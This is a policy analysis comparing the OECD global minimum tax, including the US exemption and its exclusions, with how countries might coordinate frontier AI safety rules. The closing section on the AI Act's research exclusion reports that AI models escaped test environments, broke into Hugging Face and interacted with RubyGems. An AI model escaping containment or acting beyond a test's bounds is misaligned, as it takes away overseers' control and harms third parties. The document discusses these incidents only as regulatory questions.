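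Governments that adopt AI safety rules still have reasons to want other countries to join. Developers could otherwise avoid strict rules by using data centres in countries that stay out, and each additional market strengthens the conditions on sales. Recruiting these countries may be hard. About two-thirds of countries outside the OECD have taken no meaningful steps towards Pillar Two, the global minimum tax, even though it offered many of them at least some revenue.

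Chips are the strongest incentive to offer a country that wants to host large data centres. Exporting countries could approve sales more quickly if the buyer's country licensed its largest data centres and required them to identify customers who train large models. The country would gain investment, and other countries would know who was using the chips. The offer would fail if exporters approved the same sales to countries without such laws, or if another supplier offered similar chips with no conditions. The United States would also find it awkward to demand a national safety law that it does not have itself.

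Access to models is less useful as an incentive. A threat to withhold it is believable because the American government has already cut off foreigners' access to advanced models once. But the best downloadable models are only about three months behind, which limits how much a country would lose. Withholding models can also backfire. If hospitals and power companies in a country outside the scheme couldn't use the best tools to find flaws in their software, attackers could break into their systems more easily and use them to attack others.

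Help with testing would cost less and would do no such harm. Few small countries can afford a team that can examine a frontier model. Governments that have one could share their results, train foreign officials and test how well a model's safeguards work in languages its developer neglected. They should probably send urgent warnings to every country, since a dangerous flaw can affect countries that haven't adopted the rules too, but reserve the training and detailed results for those that have.

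The law would also have to be easy to run. Noked expected domestic top-up taxes to need few additional officials, because companies would already be doing the calculations for other countries. A small country could similarly require a developer to submit the safety report it had already written for the EU, and to report serious incidents to a single contact point. Motala urges the G7 to pay for technical assistance so that poorer countries can adopt the minimum tax. The case for such help is stronger for AI, because a safety law would raise no money to pay for its own enforcement.

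Not every country needs to join at once. A country with no AI developer, no large data centre and few trained officials may have better uses for its officials' time. It could instead promise to require a licence before construction begins on any data centre above an agreed size. This would require almost nothing of it now and would make it less attractive to a developer looking for somewhere without rules.

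## The exemption of US companies, and equivalence between AI safety regimes

The United States obtained its exemption from most of Pillar Two by threatening retaliation, but the agreement rests on the claim that American taxes already achieve much the same result. Governments that want common AI safety requirements may hear a similar claim of equivalence, because most frontier developers are in the United States and China, and neither country seems likely to adopt rules that others have written.

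### From endorsement to exemption

The Biden administration endorsed the minimum tax in 2021, but Congress never passed the laws needed to apply it. On 20 January, his first day back in office, President Trump issued a White House memorandum, *The Organization for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) Global Tax Deal* (2025), declaring that the deal had no force in the United States unless Congress adopted it. He also gave the Treasury 60 days to propose responses to foreign taxes that were extraterritorial or fell disproportionately on American companies.

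Republicans in Congress turned the threat into a bill, known as section 899. According to Mondaq's *Summary of Proposed Section 899 of the US Internal Revenue Code*, the bill would have raised US tax rates by up to 20 percentage points for people, companies and even governments from countries with an undertaxed profits rule or a digital services tax.

The House of Representatives passed a version on 22 May 2025 as part of a large tax and spending bill. On 27 June the Treasury Secretary asked Congress to drop the provision because the G7 had reached an agreement. The bill became law without it on 4 July (Congressional Research Service, *Enforcement of Remedies Against Unfair Foreign Taxes*).

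The G7 (2025) published an understanding on 28 June that would exempt American groups from the income inclusion and undertaxed profits rules on both their domestic and foreign profits. The members also promised to deal with any serious profit shifting or unfair competition that resulted, and they called the removal of section 899 "crucial" to the arrangement.

The G7 could not change Pillar Two by itself, because the Inclusive Framework decides by consensus. Bloomberg Tax's *OECD’s ‘Side-by-Side’ Tax Deal for US Critiqued by 28 Countries* (2025) reported, from a confidential document, that 28 countries sent the OECD their concerns in July. Britain, France, Germany and Italy, which had joined the G7 understanding weeks earlier, wanted more economic analysis from the United States. Finland was not convinced that competition would be fair. China called any approach that targets one country "a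 violation of the principle of fair competition".

Several countries also defended their right to tax. New Zealand argued that a country may decide how much tax to charge on income that arises there or belongs to its residents. Estonia objected to an American request called the "push-down", which would count American tax on a parent company as tax paid by its foreign subsidiary. Suppose an American group owes country H €10 million of top-up tax, and the United States has already charged the parent €6 million on the same profit. With the push-down, H could collect only €4 million. American officials offered to make the push-down optional, but Estonia feared that some countries would come under pressure to accept it.

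In September, Kenneth Kies, a senior Treasury official, told House Republicans that the department would probably support reviving the retaliatory tax in section 899 if Europe did not exempt American companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Treasury Looks to Revive ‘Revenge Tax’ if OECD Deal Falls Short* (2025).

The Inclusive Framework approved the exemption on 5 January 2026 despite the objections. The final text protects what mattered most to countries with domestic top-up taxes by ruling out the push-down, so H can collect its full €10 million. It also includes a review of the exemption's effects.

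### What an approved country must have

The agreement does not name the United States in its criteria. Any member of the Inclusive Framework can seek approval for its tax system, which the OECD text says must have:

- a headline corporate tax rate of at least 20%, counting regional taxes and any general reductions
- a minimum tax of at least 15% at home, either a domestic top-up tax or another tax based on the profit in companies' accounts, that covers a substantial part of large groups' income there
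- a broad tax on its companies' foreign profits, including profits that subsidiaries have not paid out, with strong protections against profit shifting
- no material risk that its groups pay less than 15% overall on their domestic profits, or less than 15% overall on their foreign profits
- a credit for other countries' domestic top-up taxes, on the same terms as for other foreign taxes

A "material risk" is one big and likely enough that policymakers would foreseeably consider changing the tax system in response. Members judge this across all of a country's large groups together, and over time, so a country can keep its approval even if a few groups pay less than 15%.

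For financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, groups from an approved country can treat their top-up tax as zero under the income inclusion and undertaxed profits rules. They still pay domestic top-up taxes where these exist. The law firm Mayer Brown points out that if H exempted American groups from its domestic top-up tax to please the US government, the tax would lose its recognised status.

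Countries that meet only the domestic criteria can get a narrower exemption. It stops other countries from applying the undertaxed profits rule to a group's profits in its parent company's home country, but not to its profits elsewhere.

The criteria closely fit the United States, the only country that has passed them. Its federal rate is 21%, just above the required 20%. Milin and Georges, in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, argue that members designed the criteria to mirror existing American policy. They doubt that the United States presents no material risk of rates below 15%, especially after the tax breaks Congress added in 2025.

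An approved country must report important changes to its tax system within three months. The members will then "consider the best path forward", but the country does not automatically lose its approval. Because the members decide by consensus, the United States could probably block a decision to withdraw its own approval.

### What has happened since January

No other country appears to have been approved for the exemption or to have publicly applied for it. The agreement allowed for assessments of existing tax systems in the first half of 2026, but OECD Pillars' *Side by side UPE safe harbour* still lists only the United States. Other countries can apply in 2027 or 2028. Mayer Brown says some countries may change their tax laws to qualify, or some foreign groups may move their parent company to the United States.

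Governments have largely accepted the deal. The European Commission confirmed that it applies under the EU directive, and Britain announced plans to legislate. G7 finance ministers welcomed it in May 2026, according to Orbitax's *G7 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors Welcome Global Minimum Tax Side-by-Side*. The same month, the OECD recognised domestic top-up taxes in the Bahamas, Kenya, Kuwait and Oman (EY, 2026).

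The members must finish their review, called a stocktake, by 2029. They will look at how many countries have domestic top-up taxes, whether some groups have gained an unfair advantage, and whether profits are moving to low-tax countries without such taxes. They have promised to act on any substantial risk they find but have not specified how.

In June the Alliance for Competitive Taxation, a business group, asked the Treasury to make sure that the OECD's planned "integrity" guidance does not target American companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Businesses Urge Treasury to Protect Them in Global Tax Deal* (2026).

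### Whether the exemption saved the tax or hollowed it out

The cost of the exemption depends on how much the United States taxes its own companies. According to Milin and Georges, the US minimum tax on foreign profits has a rate of 12.6% to 14%, depending on how much foreign tax the company has paid. The tax applies to all of a company's foreign profits combined, so high taxes in one country can offset low taxes in another.

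Suppose a German group and an American group each earn €100 million in country H, which taxes profit at 5%, and €100 million in country J, which taxes it at 25%. Each group pays a total of €30 million to the two countries. Germany then collects €10 million of top-up tax on its group's profit in H. The United States collects nothing, because its group has paid 15% on its combined profit of €200 million, which is above the US minimum.

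| | German group's total tax | American group's total tax |
|---|---|---|
| H has no domestic top-up tax | €40m | €30m |
| H has a domestic top-up tax | €40m | €40m |

The exemption gives the American group an advantage only where the host country has no domestic top-up tax. By 2026, 62 countries and territories had one, including most tax havens, so the advantage is much smaller than it would have been in 2021.

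The exemption may also widen that gap by changing the havens' incentives. Mason's argument that low-tax countries cannot escape the minimum tax assumes that another country will collect any tax they don't. For American groups this is no longer true. Suppose American groups report €1 billion of profit in H, which collects €150 million from them at 15%. If H repealed its top-up tax and went back to 5%, it would collect more than before if the lower rate attracted over €2 billion of extra profit from American groups. A small haven might consider that a reasonable gamble.

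So far havens have not taken it. Countries were still adding domestic top-up taxes in 2026, but the exemption is less than a year old, and a country that has just passed a tax is unlikely to repeal it immediately. Repeals are the evidence to watch for in the 2029 review.

The revenue estimates support both readings. The OECD now expects the minimum tax to raise $91 billion to $155 billion a year with the exemption and the new relief for tax incentives in place, according to EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026). Before the tax began, the OECD projected $155 billion to $192 billion, as Thomas of Reuters reported, so the middle of the range has fallen by almost a third.

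The exemption explains only part of that fall. *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the tax, also attributes it to the many safe harbours, a decline in profit shifting before the tax began, and the fact that only about 55 of the original 140 jurisdictions have started to apply the tax. The estimates compare the present system with a world that has no minimum tax, so they do not show how much the exemption costs.

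By the same comparison, the OECD (2026) expects the tax to reduce profit shifting by 23% to 45% and to narrow the differences between countries' effective tax rates by 19% to 25%. In 2024, the first year of the tax, effective rates for the groups it covers rose by one to two percentage points compared with smaller groups, and there was no sign that the covered groups cut investment or jobs. Those figures predate the exemption, so they are evidence that the tax works, but they can't show whether the exemption did any damage.

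Critics quoted by RegFollower think the deal exempts powerful companies, locks in billions of lost revenue and moves the momentum for reform to the United Nations. Milin and Georges call it a regrettable setback but prefer it to abandoning the tax or facing American retaliation. They also think governments have little interest in returning to the race to the bottom.

Milin and Georges have the stronger argument for now, because a hollow tax would not be raising billions for Ireland, partly from American companies. But the exemption removed the backstop for companies from the world's largest economy, and the system now depends on low-tax countries continuing to find their own top-up taxes worthwhile. Whether the exemption saved the tax depends on what would have happened without it. The House had already passed section 899 once, so other governments had good reason to take the threat seriously.

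### What an AI equivalence test would check

Suppose country A requires frontier developers to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Country H has different rules and asks A to let H's developers follow those instead. If A agrees, those developers deal with one regulator instead of two, but if it agrees too easily, it lets in models that its own rules would have stopped.

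No published proposal seems to adapt the tax criteria to AI, so what follows is an inference from how they work. A would first need to know which developers and models H's law covers. The tax criteria require a minimum tax that applies to a substantial part of large groups' income. Covering a substantial share of AI developers would probably not be enough, since a developer that H's law leaves out may be the most dangerous one.

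The tax criteria also treat domestic and foreign profits separately, because a country can tax one properly but not the other. Similarly, H could protect its own people but not people abroad. Its regulator might check that a model refuses dangerous requests in H's language but not in A's, or learn of a serious flaw and warn only companies in H. A should therefore check whether H's rules cover harm abroad and whether H would share urgent warnings.

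Equivalence also depends on H's regulator, because a strict law achieves little if officials cannot examine a model before release, lack the staff to understand it, or have no power to stop it. A would also need to hear about changes quickly. The three months that the tax agreement allows for reporting a new law would be too long if H dropped a testing requirement the week before its developer released a model. A review three years after the start would also come too late, because developers will have replaced their models several times by then.

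The hardest criterion to copy is that there is no material risk of tax rates below 15%. Members can check this against companies' accounts and tax payments, but AI safety has no equivalent figure. Instead, A's experts and H's regulator could separately examine the same few models and compare their findings. If H's regulator missed dangers that A's experts found, A would have a concrete reason to refuse. The comparison would show how well H tests models, but not how H would act if a test result threatened its most valuable company.

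A also needs to settle its criteria before it knows who will apply. The tax criteria fitted American law partly because members wrote them for the United States. An AI test written that way might require only that developers publish a safety framework and cooperate with voluntary government testing, and a careless developer could do both.

### American, European and Chinese rules under the test

None of the main AI regimes would clearly pass such a test in December 2026.

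| What A would ask | EU | American states | US federal government | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law require developers to manage catastrophic risks? | Yes | Yes in California; New York follows in January 2027 and Illinois mostly in 2028 | No, the framework is voluntary | Mostly guidance |
| Does it cover models used only inside the company? | Disputed | Partly | Unknown | Unclear |
| Can officials stop a dangerous model? | Yes, in the EU market | They rely mainly on fines | They have blocked foreigners' access | Yes, for services to the public |
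| Can outsiders read the rules? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, apart from how officials apply them |

The US federal government would struggle most with the last question, because A cannot accept a framework it cannot read. The June 2026 order also selects models by their hacking ability, so A would learn little about whether anyone had tested a model's ability to help with biological weapons.

The June export controls show that the US government can act against a leading developer without waiting for a new law. But officials used a power meant for national security, without published safety criteria, and blocked only foreigners. Country A could reasonably conclude that the United States can stop a dangerous model, but not that it would do so to protect people in A.

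State laws are a better basis for an American application. The tax agreement counts regional taxes towards the 20% headline rate, but it uses the lowest combined national and regional rate in the country. A country whose combined rates range from 18% to 25% therefore counts as having an 18% rate. If A applied this rule to AI, the United States would get no credit for California's law, because many states have no frontier AI law.

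That would be too harsh. A company can keep its profit out of a high-tax state, but a developer that sells its models throughout the United States has to follow the strictest state laws anyway. It would be better to ask whether a developer could avoid all of these laws. One that sold its models in California could not. A laboratory probably could if it was in a state with no such law and sold nothing in the states that have one, and it might be the one that worries A most.

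A would find gaps in the state laws even for the developers they cover. California lets each developer choose its own limits on risk, and its maximum fine of $1 million is tiny for a large company. But developers there must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, which is a clearer requirement than anything in the EU's rules. The state laws may also not last. A federal ban on such laws, like the one the House passed in 2025, could suddenly remove A's reason for approving the United States, so A would need the power to withdraw its approval just as quickly.

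The EU comes closest to passing, because its duties are binding, public and enforceable. The main weakness is the AI Act's exemption for research and testing before sale. The EU has also not yet fined a frontier developer or withdrawn a model, so A would have almost no enforcement record to judge.

China has the opposite problem from California. Its regulators have a great deal of power over AI companies, but they use it mostly to control content, and the national framework that discusses loss of control is only guidance. A Chinese regulator could perhaps assure A that a developer had tested its model for dangerous abilities, but no Chinese law yet requires such tests. Many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, so an assurance would be useful only if A received it before publication.

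A could recognise parts of these regimes instead of approving or rejecting each as a whole. The lesser tax exemption already works this way, recognising a country's taxes on domestic income but not its taxes on foreign income. A might accept incident reports that a developer has already written for New York, but still require its own tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. The developer would avoid writing the same report twice, and A would not have to treat the whole American system as equivalent to its own.

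### Foreign assurances and emergency powers

In December 2024 a group of experts suggested something similar for Britain, which was then preparing a law on frontier AI. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) summarises their meeting at Oxford University. The experts said Britain should rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it can, but keep the power to prevent harm directly in an emergency. They would limit the law to developers whose AI threatens Britain with "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects".

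The proposal responds to the fact that most frontier developers are outside Britain. A law that ignored them would achieve little, but a British regulator that tried to supervise them all would duplicate other regulators' work and provoke disputes about jurisdiction. Caputo and colleagues hope that regulators in different countries will eventually exchange assurances, though they accept that no country can set up this system alone.

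Normally, H's regulator would examine a model and Britain would accept the conclusion. But if criminals used the model to break into British hospitals while H's regulator was still investigating, Britain could order the developer to suspend access in Britain immediately. The tax exemption has no such reserve power. If an American group pays 5% tax in a country without a domestic top-up tax, Germany cannot collect the difference, however large, and has to wait for the review.

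Emergency powers are much more useful for AI than for tax, where a few days' delay in collection rarely matters. With them, Britain can suspend a service on its own territory, but it cannot recall files that people have already downloaded or force a foreign laboratory to secure its tests. Caputo and colleagues propose offering developers of open-weight models free testing and safety certification to draw them into the system before they release their models. This would appeal to a small laboratory that wants a good reputation, but much less to one that expects to fail the tests.

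The condition for applying the law may also be too broad. Almost any frontier model could foreseeably help someone commit a serious crime, so the condition could justify intervening against nearly every large developer. Foreign governments would then doubt whether Britain meant to rely on them. A narrower condition would help, such as requiring evidence that a particular model is causing serious harm or that the foreign regulator has stopped doing its job.

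The proposal depends on a credible foreign regulator. For American developers, Britain would have to rely on either state officials, whose powers are limited, or a federal government that does not publish its rules. The proposal therefore works best between countries that already supervise their developers, and it helps less with holdouts.

### American pressure on foreign digital rules

The United States might challenge any AI rules that burden its developers, as it has challenged other digital rules. Section 899 targeted digital services taxes as well as the undertaxed profits rule. In a social media post in August 2025, President Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or digital market regulations. The United States carries out some of its trade threats. EY reported that in July 2026 it imposed an additional 25% duty on many Brazilian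 goods after a year-long investigation into Brazil's policies.

In the tax dispute, the United States rejected rules that let a country tax profits earned elsewhere, but accepted domestic top-up taxes, which a country charges on profits earned within its borders. This suggests that the United States could also accept local AI rules. A country might keep the right to test models sold on its territory but give up any claim to regulate what their developers do in California.

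One reason to doubt this is that digital services taxes also apply to local sales, and the United States attacked them anyway because they fall mostly on American companies. Domestic top-up taxes, by contrast, fall on large groups from every country, many of them European or Japanese. Strict rules for frontier developers would be more like digital services taxes, since they would apply mainly to a few American companies and their Chinese competitors.

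Domestic top-up taxes are also easier for American companies to accept because the United States gives a credit for them. When H collects another €10 million, the group may owe less tax in the United States. A developer that spends €10 million on tests for A gets nothing back unless the United States accepts the same tests for its own requirements.

Another difference is that a top-up tax in H affects only the profit in H. A developer usually prefers to train one model for the whole world, so a requirement in a large market like the EU can change what Americans use. American officials could call such a rule extraterritorial even though it applies only to local sales.

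Local AI rules are therefore more exposed to American pressure than domestic top-up taxes were. Governments could make these rules harder to attack by imposing the same duties on every developer, including their own, and by accepting American test results where these are good enough. The EU's market is large enough that it could resist American pressure for longer than a small country could. It gave way on the undertaxed profits rule, but that rule brought it little revenue from American companies, and the AI Act matters more to the EU's control over its own market.

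Even if local rules survived, they would protect people less than domestic top-up taxes protect revenue. H's tax ensures that profits in H are taxed at the full minimum rate, whatever other countries do. A's rules can keep a dangerous model out of shops and offices in A, but they can't keep out a disease that someone used the model to create elsewhere. The law suggested earlier, which would let a developer sell in A only if it secured all its tests worldwide, would address more of the danger. But it is also the AI rule most like the undertaxed profits rule, so it is the one the US government would be most likely to fight.

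### If both large countries stay out

With US companies exempt, Pillar Two's income inclusion and undertaxed profits rules still apply to groups from Germany, Japan, Korea and many other countries. AI safety rules that exempted American developers, however, would exclude most of the companies they were written for. If they exempted Chinese developers as well, they would cover hardly any frontier developers.

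China would have a strong argument for equal treatment. It objected in 2025 to an approach that favoured one country, and the final tax agreement at least offers other countries the same criteria. If A accepted American developers who are under no binding federal safety law, it could not easily reject Chinese developers on the grounds that their safety framework is only guidance. A could still exclude them for national security reasons, but it would then be choosing developers by alliance rather than safety.

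The United States and China can also each use the other as a reason to stay out. American politicians have argued that regulation would let China win, and Chinese officials can point out that the United States has no federal AI safety law. In the tax case, the United States at least had its own minimum tax to offer in place of Pillar Two. It could compare that tax with the common rules point by point, and other countries could argue about whether it was strict enough. Neither the United States nor China has a comparable national law on frontier AI.

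A and its partners would therefore do better to postpone any general exemption and recognise individual duties as each country makes them binding. If Congress required developers to report serious incidents, A could accept those reports straight away. If China required developers to test whether their models help with making biological weapons, and let foreign experts check a sample of the tests, A could accept the results. Each step would save that country's developers some duplicated work, and neither the US nor China would need to wait for the other.

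This approach would fail if the US government insisted on a complete exemption and backed the demand with tariffs. Other governments might then decide, as they did with the tax, that a partial system is better than a trade war. They should at least ask for terms like those that protected domestic top-up taxes, above all a written promise that each country can keep applying its own rules to every model sold on its territory.

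## Exclusions from the tax and from AI safety rules

American groups escape parts of Pillar Two because of where they are based, but the rules also exclude some companies and profits regardless of nationality. These exclusions determine how much of the 15% minimum a company has to pay. AI safety laws also have exclusions, such as those for armies and research.

### What the minimum tax leaves out

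| Exclusion | Limit | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller groups | Revenue below €750 million in at least three of the last four years | Cost of compliance |
| Shipping | Profit from international shipping | Many countries tax ships by tonnage instead of profit |
| Pension and investment funds | The fund itself, but generally not the businesses it owns | The fund's investors or pensioners pay tax later |
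| Small local operations | Average revenue below €10 million and profit below €1 million in a country | Little tax at stake |
| Groups new to foreign markets | No undertaxed profits rule for five years, if the group is in at most six countries and has at most €50 million of tangible assets abroad | Time to expand |
| Real activity | A share of payroll and tangible assets in each country | Compromise over the purpose of the tax |

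*A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only* (2024) explains the revenue threshold as a balance between limiting profit shifting and limiting paperwork. Tax authorities also had country-by-country reports already from groups above the threshold. The threshold also lets countries tax large and small groups differently. In the paper's model, countries start to tax smaller groups at less than the minimum rate as that rate rises.

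The last exclusion, a deduction for companies with real staff and factories, caused the most argument. *The Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Tax Competition* (Devereux and Vella, 2023) traces the argument to a disagreement about what Pillar Two was for. Some governments wanted only to stop companies shifting profit on paper, so they asked for a generous deduction. Others wanted to limit tax competition of every kind, and opposed the deduction or would accept only a small one. The OECD's documents do not name the countries on either side. A 2021 brochure explains that the deduction lets governments keep offering incentives for projects such as building a hotel or a factory.

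### How the deduction works

Before calculating its top-up tax in a country, a group deducts a percentage of its payroll there and a percentage of the value of its tangible assets. In 2023 the rates were 10% for payroll and 8% for assets. They are 9.4% and 7.4% in 2026, and both will reach 5% in 2033. The full formula is:

top-up tax = (15% − effective tax rate) × (profit − deduction)

The deduction does not change the effective tax rate and reduces only the profit on which the group owes the difference. The table applies the final 5% rates to the group that pays €5 million in tax on its €100 million profit in country H, first if it has few staff and assets there and then if it has many.

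| | Few staff and assets | Many staff and assets |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll in H | €40m | €600m |
| Tangible assets in H | €50m | €1,400m |
| Deduction | €4.5m | €100m |
| Profit above the deduction | €95.5m | 0 |
| Top-up tax at 10% | €9.55m | 0 |
| Total tax | €14.55m | €5m |

With many staff and assets, the group owes no top-up tax although it still pays only 5%.

The deduction is a rough way of separating real profit from paper profit, since a subsidiary that holds patents and employs nobody has nothing to deduct. But it is based on an assumed 5% return on payroll and assets. If the €2 billion of payroll and assets in the last column earned only 2%, or €40 million, the group could shift another €60 million of profit into H without owing top-up tax.

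### Where the floor is

Devereux and Vella show that the minimum applies only to profit above the deduction. Suppose the group can deduct €40 million of its €100 million profit. If H taxes the full €100 million at 15%, the group pays €15 million. If H abolishes its ordinary corporate tax and relies on a domestic top-up tax, the group pays 15% of the remaining €60 million, or €9 million. H can therefore save the group €6 million without any of that money going to another country's tax authority.

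The floor is therefore highest for very profitable businesses with few staff and assets. It does not apply to a factory that earns 5% or less on its payroll and assets.

The rules can encourage a country to cut its ordinary tax. Suppose H charged 10% before Pillar Two, and the group can exclude half of its €100 million profit from the top-up tax. The group now owes a 5% top-up on the other €50 million, which raises its bill from €10 million to €12.5 million. H can restore the old bill by cutting its ordinary rate to 5%. The group then pays €5 million in ordinary tax and €5 million in top-up tax, so H still collects €10 million.

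*The Global Minimum Tax, Investment Incentives and Asymmetric Tax Competition* (Chen, 2024) reaches a similar result with a model of two countries that each try to maximise tax revenue. If the minimum rate is high enough, countries set their own rates below it to attract real investment. Earlier models did not produce this result because they assumed that no country could set a rate below the minimum. Ireland fits Chen's model, since the country kept its 12.5% rate and tops it up to 15% for large groups. However, the evidence that countries compete for factories is weaker than the evidence that they compete for profits shifted on paper, so governments may undercut the minimum less than the model predicts.

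### Subsidies, refundable credits and the 2026 relief

Countries can go below even this floor by giving money back to companies, because the rules mostly count a grant as extra profit instead of a tax cut. They treat a refundable tax credit the same way if the country pays out any part the company cannot use against its tax in cash within four years.

The form of the support makes a large difference to how much of it the group keeps. Suppose H charges the group €15 million. Leaving the activity deduction aside, an ordinary €10 million credit would lower the group's tax rate to 5%, and the top-up tax would take back the whole €10 million. A refundable credit of the same size would count as income, so the group would have paid €15 million on a profit of €110 million. It would owe only €1.5 million more to reach 15%, and would keep €8.5 million of the credit.

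This favours governments that can afford to pay companies in cash. Poor countries used to attract factories with ten-year tax holidays, which required no money up front. Koch and colleagues find that low-tax countries still compete through incentives tied to real activity and through tax regimes designed to fit Pillar Two. They expect the minimum tax to change the form of tax competition, not end it.

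In January 2026 the Inclusive Framework also agreed to let groups count some ordinary tax incentives as if they were tax paid, for financial years starting in 2026 or later. According to the OECD, the incentive must be generally available and depend either on what the company spends or on how much it physically produces in the country. Credits for research spending or for each unit of electricity generated can qualify, but cash grants and a low tax rate on all profit do not.

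A cap limits the relief to 5.5% of the group's payroll or of its yearly depreciation in the country, whichever is greater. A group can instead choose a cap of 1% of the value of its tangible assets, excluding land. Suppose H has a 15% tax, but a €10 million research credit reduces the group's bill to €5 million. With a payroll of €40 million and little depreciation, the group can add back €2.2 million, which raises its rate to 7.2%. Its top-up tax falls from €9.55 million to about €7.45 million.

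The relief is worth much more to businesses with expensive equipment. A group that spends €2 billion on a data centre and writes the cost off over five years has €400 million of depreciation a year, so its cap is €22 million.

The OECD defends the relief by arguing that incentives linked to real activity carry less risk of profit shifting, and that the cap preserves a floor. The first point is reasonable, because a company has to spend money to benefit. But the relief also gives governments more room to outbid each other for that spending. It moves Pillar Two closer to what the governments that cared only about profit shifting wanted.

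### What the exclusions cost, and what the tax has changed

Devereux and Vella summarise a study of European companies that is the best available guide to the cost of the deduction. The average company could deduct about 57% of its profit in the first year of the tax and 41% after ten years. For all the companies combined, the deductible shares of total profit were 37% and 23%. These are lower because the most profitable companies tend to have few staff and assets relative to their profits.

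These percentages probably overstate the lost revenue. Top-up tax is due only on low-taxed profit, and much of that profit is in havens where companies have little real activity and so can deduct little. The Cato Institute lists income exclusions among the causes of the tax's disappointing revenue, but not as the main one.

In *Expected burdens of the global minimum tax*, Baumgart, Blaufus and Paczkowski examined listed groups' financial disclosures and found that the expected cost of the tax is highly concentrated in a few companies. Governments may therefore lose little revenue by exempting thousands of small groups, but could lose a lot through a concession that benefits a few very profitable ones.

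Evidence on profit shifting still consists mostly of forecasts, such as the one the OECD (2026) published in July. *Global Minimum Tax and Profit Shifting* (Boukal, Janský and Palanský, 2025) uses tax returns and other records of all multinationals active in Slovakia, and concludes that the tax could lead most of them to shift less profit. It does not measure what companies did after the tax began.

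The OECD's study of 2024 found slightly higher effective tax rates and no sign of lower investment or employment. Because it relies on consolidated accounts, it can show that a group paid more tax, but not whether the group moved profit out of a haven. Companies may also have reacted before 2024, and KPMG's *OECD* (2026) notes that the study looks for such early changes. One year is too short to judge investment, since companies plan factories years ahead.

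Countries also have not clearly raised their ordinary tax rates in response. Chen cites a 2023 estimate by the International Monetary Fund that the average rate would rise from 22.2% to 24.3%. The OECD's average, which covers different countries, was no higher in 2026 than in 2020.

### Why one exclusion can matter more in AI

If an exclusion removes a tenth of low-taxed profit from the minimum tax, governments lose about a tenth of the tax's revenue. They lose somewhat more if the excluded profit is taxed unusually lightly, but the loss stays roughly proportional to the profit excluded.

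AI risk may be much less evenly spread. Suppose nine of ten frontier developers are careful, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The tenth is careless, and its chance is 1 in 1,000. If a law made the nine perfectly safe but excluded the tenth, about 92% of the total risk would remain. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show why the number of developers a law covers is a poor measure of how much danger it removes. It matters more whether the law excludes harmless cases or the most dangerous ones.

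### Small developers and open-weight models

A smaller group excluded from Pillar Two can escape only a limited amount of top-up tax. A group with revenue of €700 million, for example, can hardly make more than that in profit, so it escapes at most about €105 million in tax, and usually far less. An AI developer's revenue does not limit the harm it can do, so a revenue threshold like California's can leave out a well-funded laboratory with a dangerous model.

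Most small AI companies are harmless because they build products on other companies' models or train modest ones. A law can exempt them by basing its threshold on the model instead of the company's accounts, as the EU does with its threshold for the computing used in training.

The EU also tries to separate harmless open-source AI from dangerous open-source AI. *Article 2 Scope*, which defines what the AI Act covers, excludes systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, fall under the Act's bans or have to meet its transparency duties. Developers of open general-purpose models can skip some documentation unless their models pose large-scale risks. These exemptions therefore mainly benefit hobbyists, researchers and small projects.

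A blanket exclusion for open-weight models would be much more dangerous. Outsiders can examine an open model more thoroughly than a closed one, which is a good reason to keep paperwork light for weaker open models. But nobody can withdraw a dangerous open model after its release, so testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones.

### Military and national security use

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company makes them. The official reasons, given in *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), are that EU countries remain responsible for their own national security and that international law governs military activity.

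This leaves out some of the riskiest uses of AI, such as finding ways into an enemy's computer networks or choosing targets. International law restricts how armies fight, but it does little to make a laboratory protect a model's files from theft or keep a hacking test sealed off from the internet. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to notice carelessness.

The word "exclusively" narrows the exception, so a developer that sells a model to both the public and an army must still make the public version meet the Act's requirements. A laboratory that works only for a defence ministry would be exempt. The boundary is less clear for security services. Verfassungsblog, a blog on constitutional law, warns that national security is hard to distinguish from public security, which the exception does not mention. For example, an intelligence agency might use a surveillance system to find spies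 while a police force uses the same system to find burglars.

Governments added the exclusion in the last stage of the negotiations, and the Act might not have passed without something like it. Few states would let a foreign regulator inspect their weapons. A narrower exclusion could still require military laboratories to follow the same security rules as commercial ones and have the country's own officials check compliance in secret. Other countries would then have to trust those officials or negotiate a treaty.

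### Research and testing before release

The AI Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. This is sensible for most research. A university team that trains a small model to study how it learns endangers nobody, and would waste months on documents written for commercial products. But the exclusion can also cover a frontier developer that turns off a model's safeguards and tests how well it can hack, as OpenAI did before its models broke into Hugging Face.

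Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from tests. The European Commission believes it does. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that developers must assess and reduce large-scale risks, including loss of control, from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. The AI Office has acted on this view. According to Constantin, its questions in October included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape. Soares also reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software.

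The European Commission's position is harder to defend because its own guidance, *Scope and objectives*, says that research, development and prototyping before release "are not subject to this regulation". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, calls the Act product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market. He sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

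The two positions are compatible for a model that the developer later sells. The developer could experiment freely until it put the model on the market. It would then have to show that it had managed the risks since training began, and a reckless test could count against it. This reading would not cover a prototype that the developer never sells, such as the more capable of the models in the Hugging Face incident.

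The exclusion also applies only before a model is on the market, so it would not protect tests of a model that customers can already buy. It does not cover "testing in real world conditions" either, and the Commission could argue that a test fell under that phrase once the model attacked a real company. This argument seems weak, because the developers meant to run closed exercises and the phrase more naturally describes a deliberate trial outside the laboratory.

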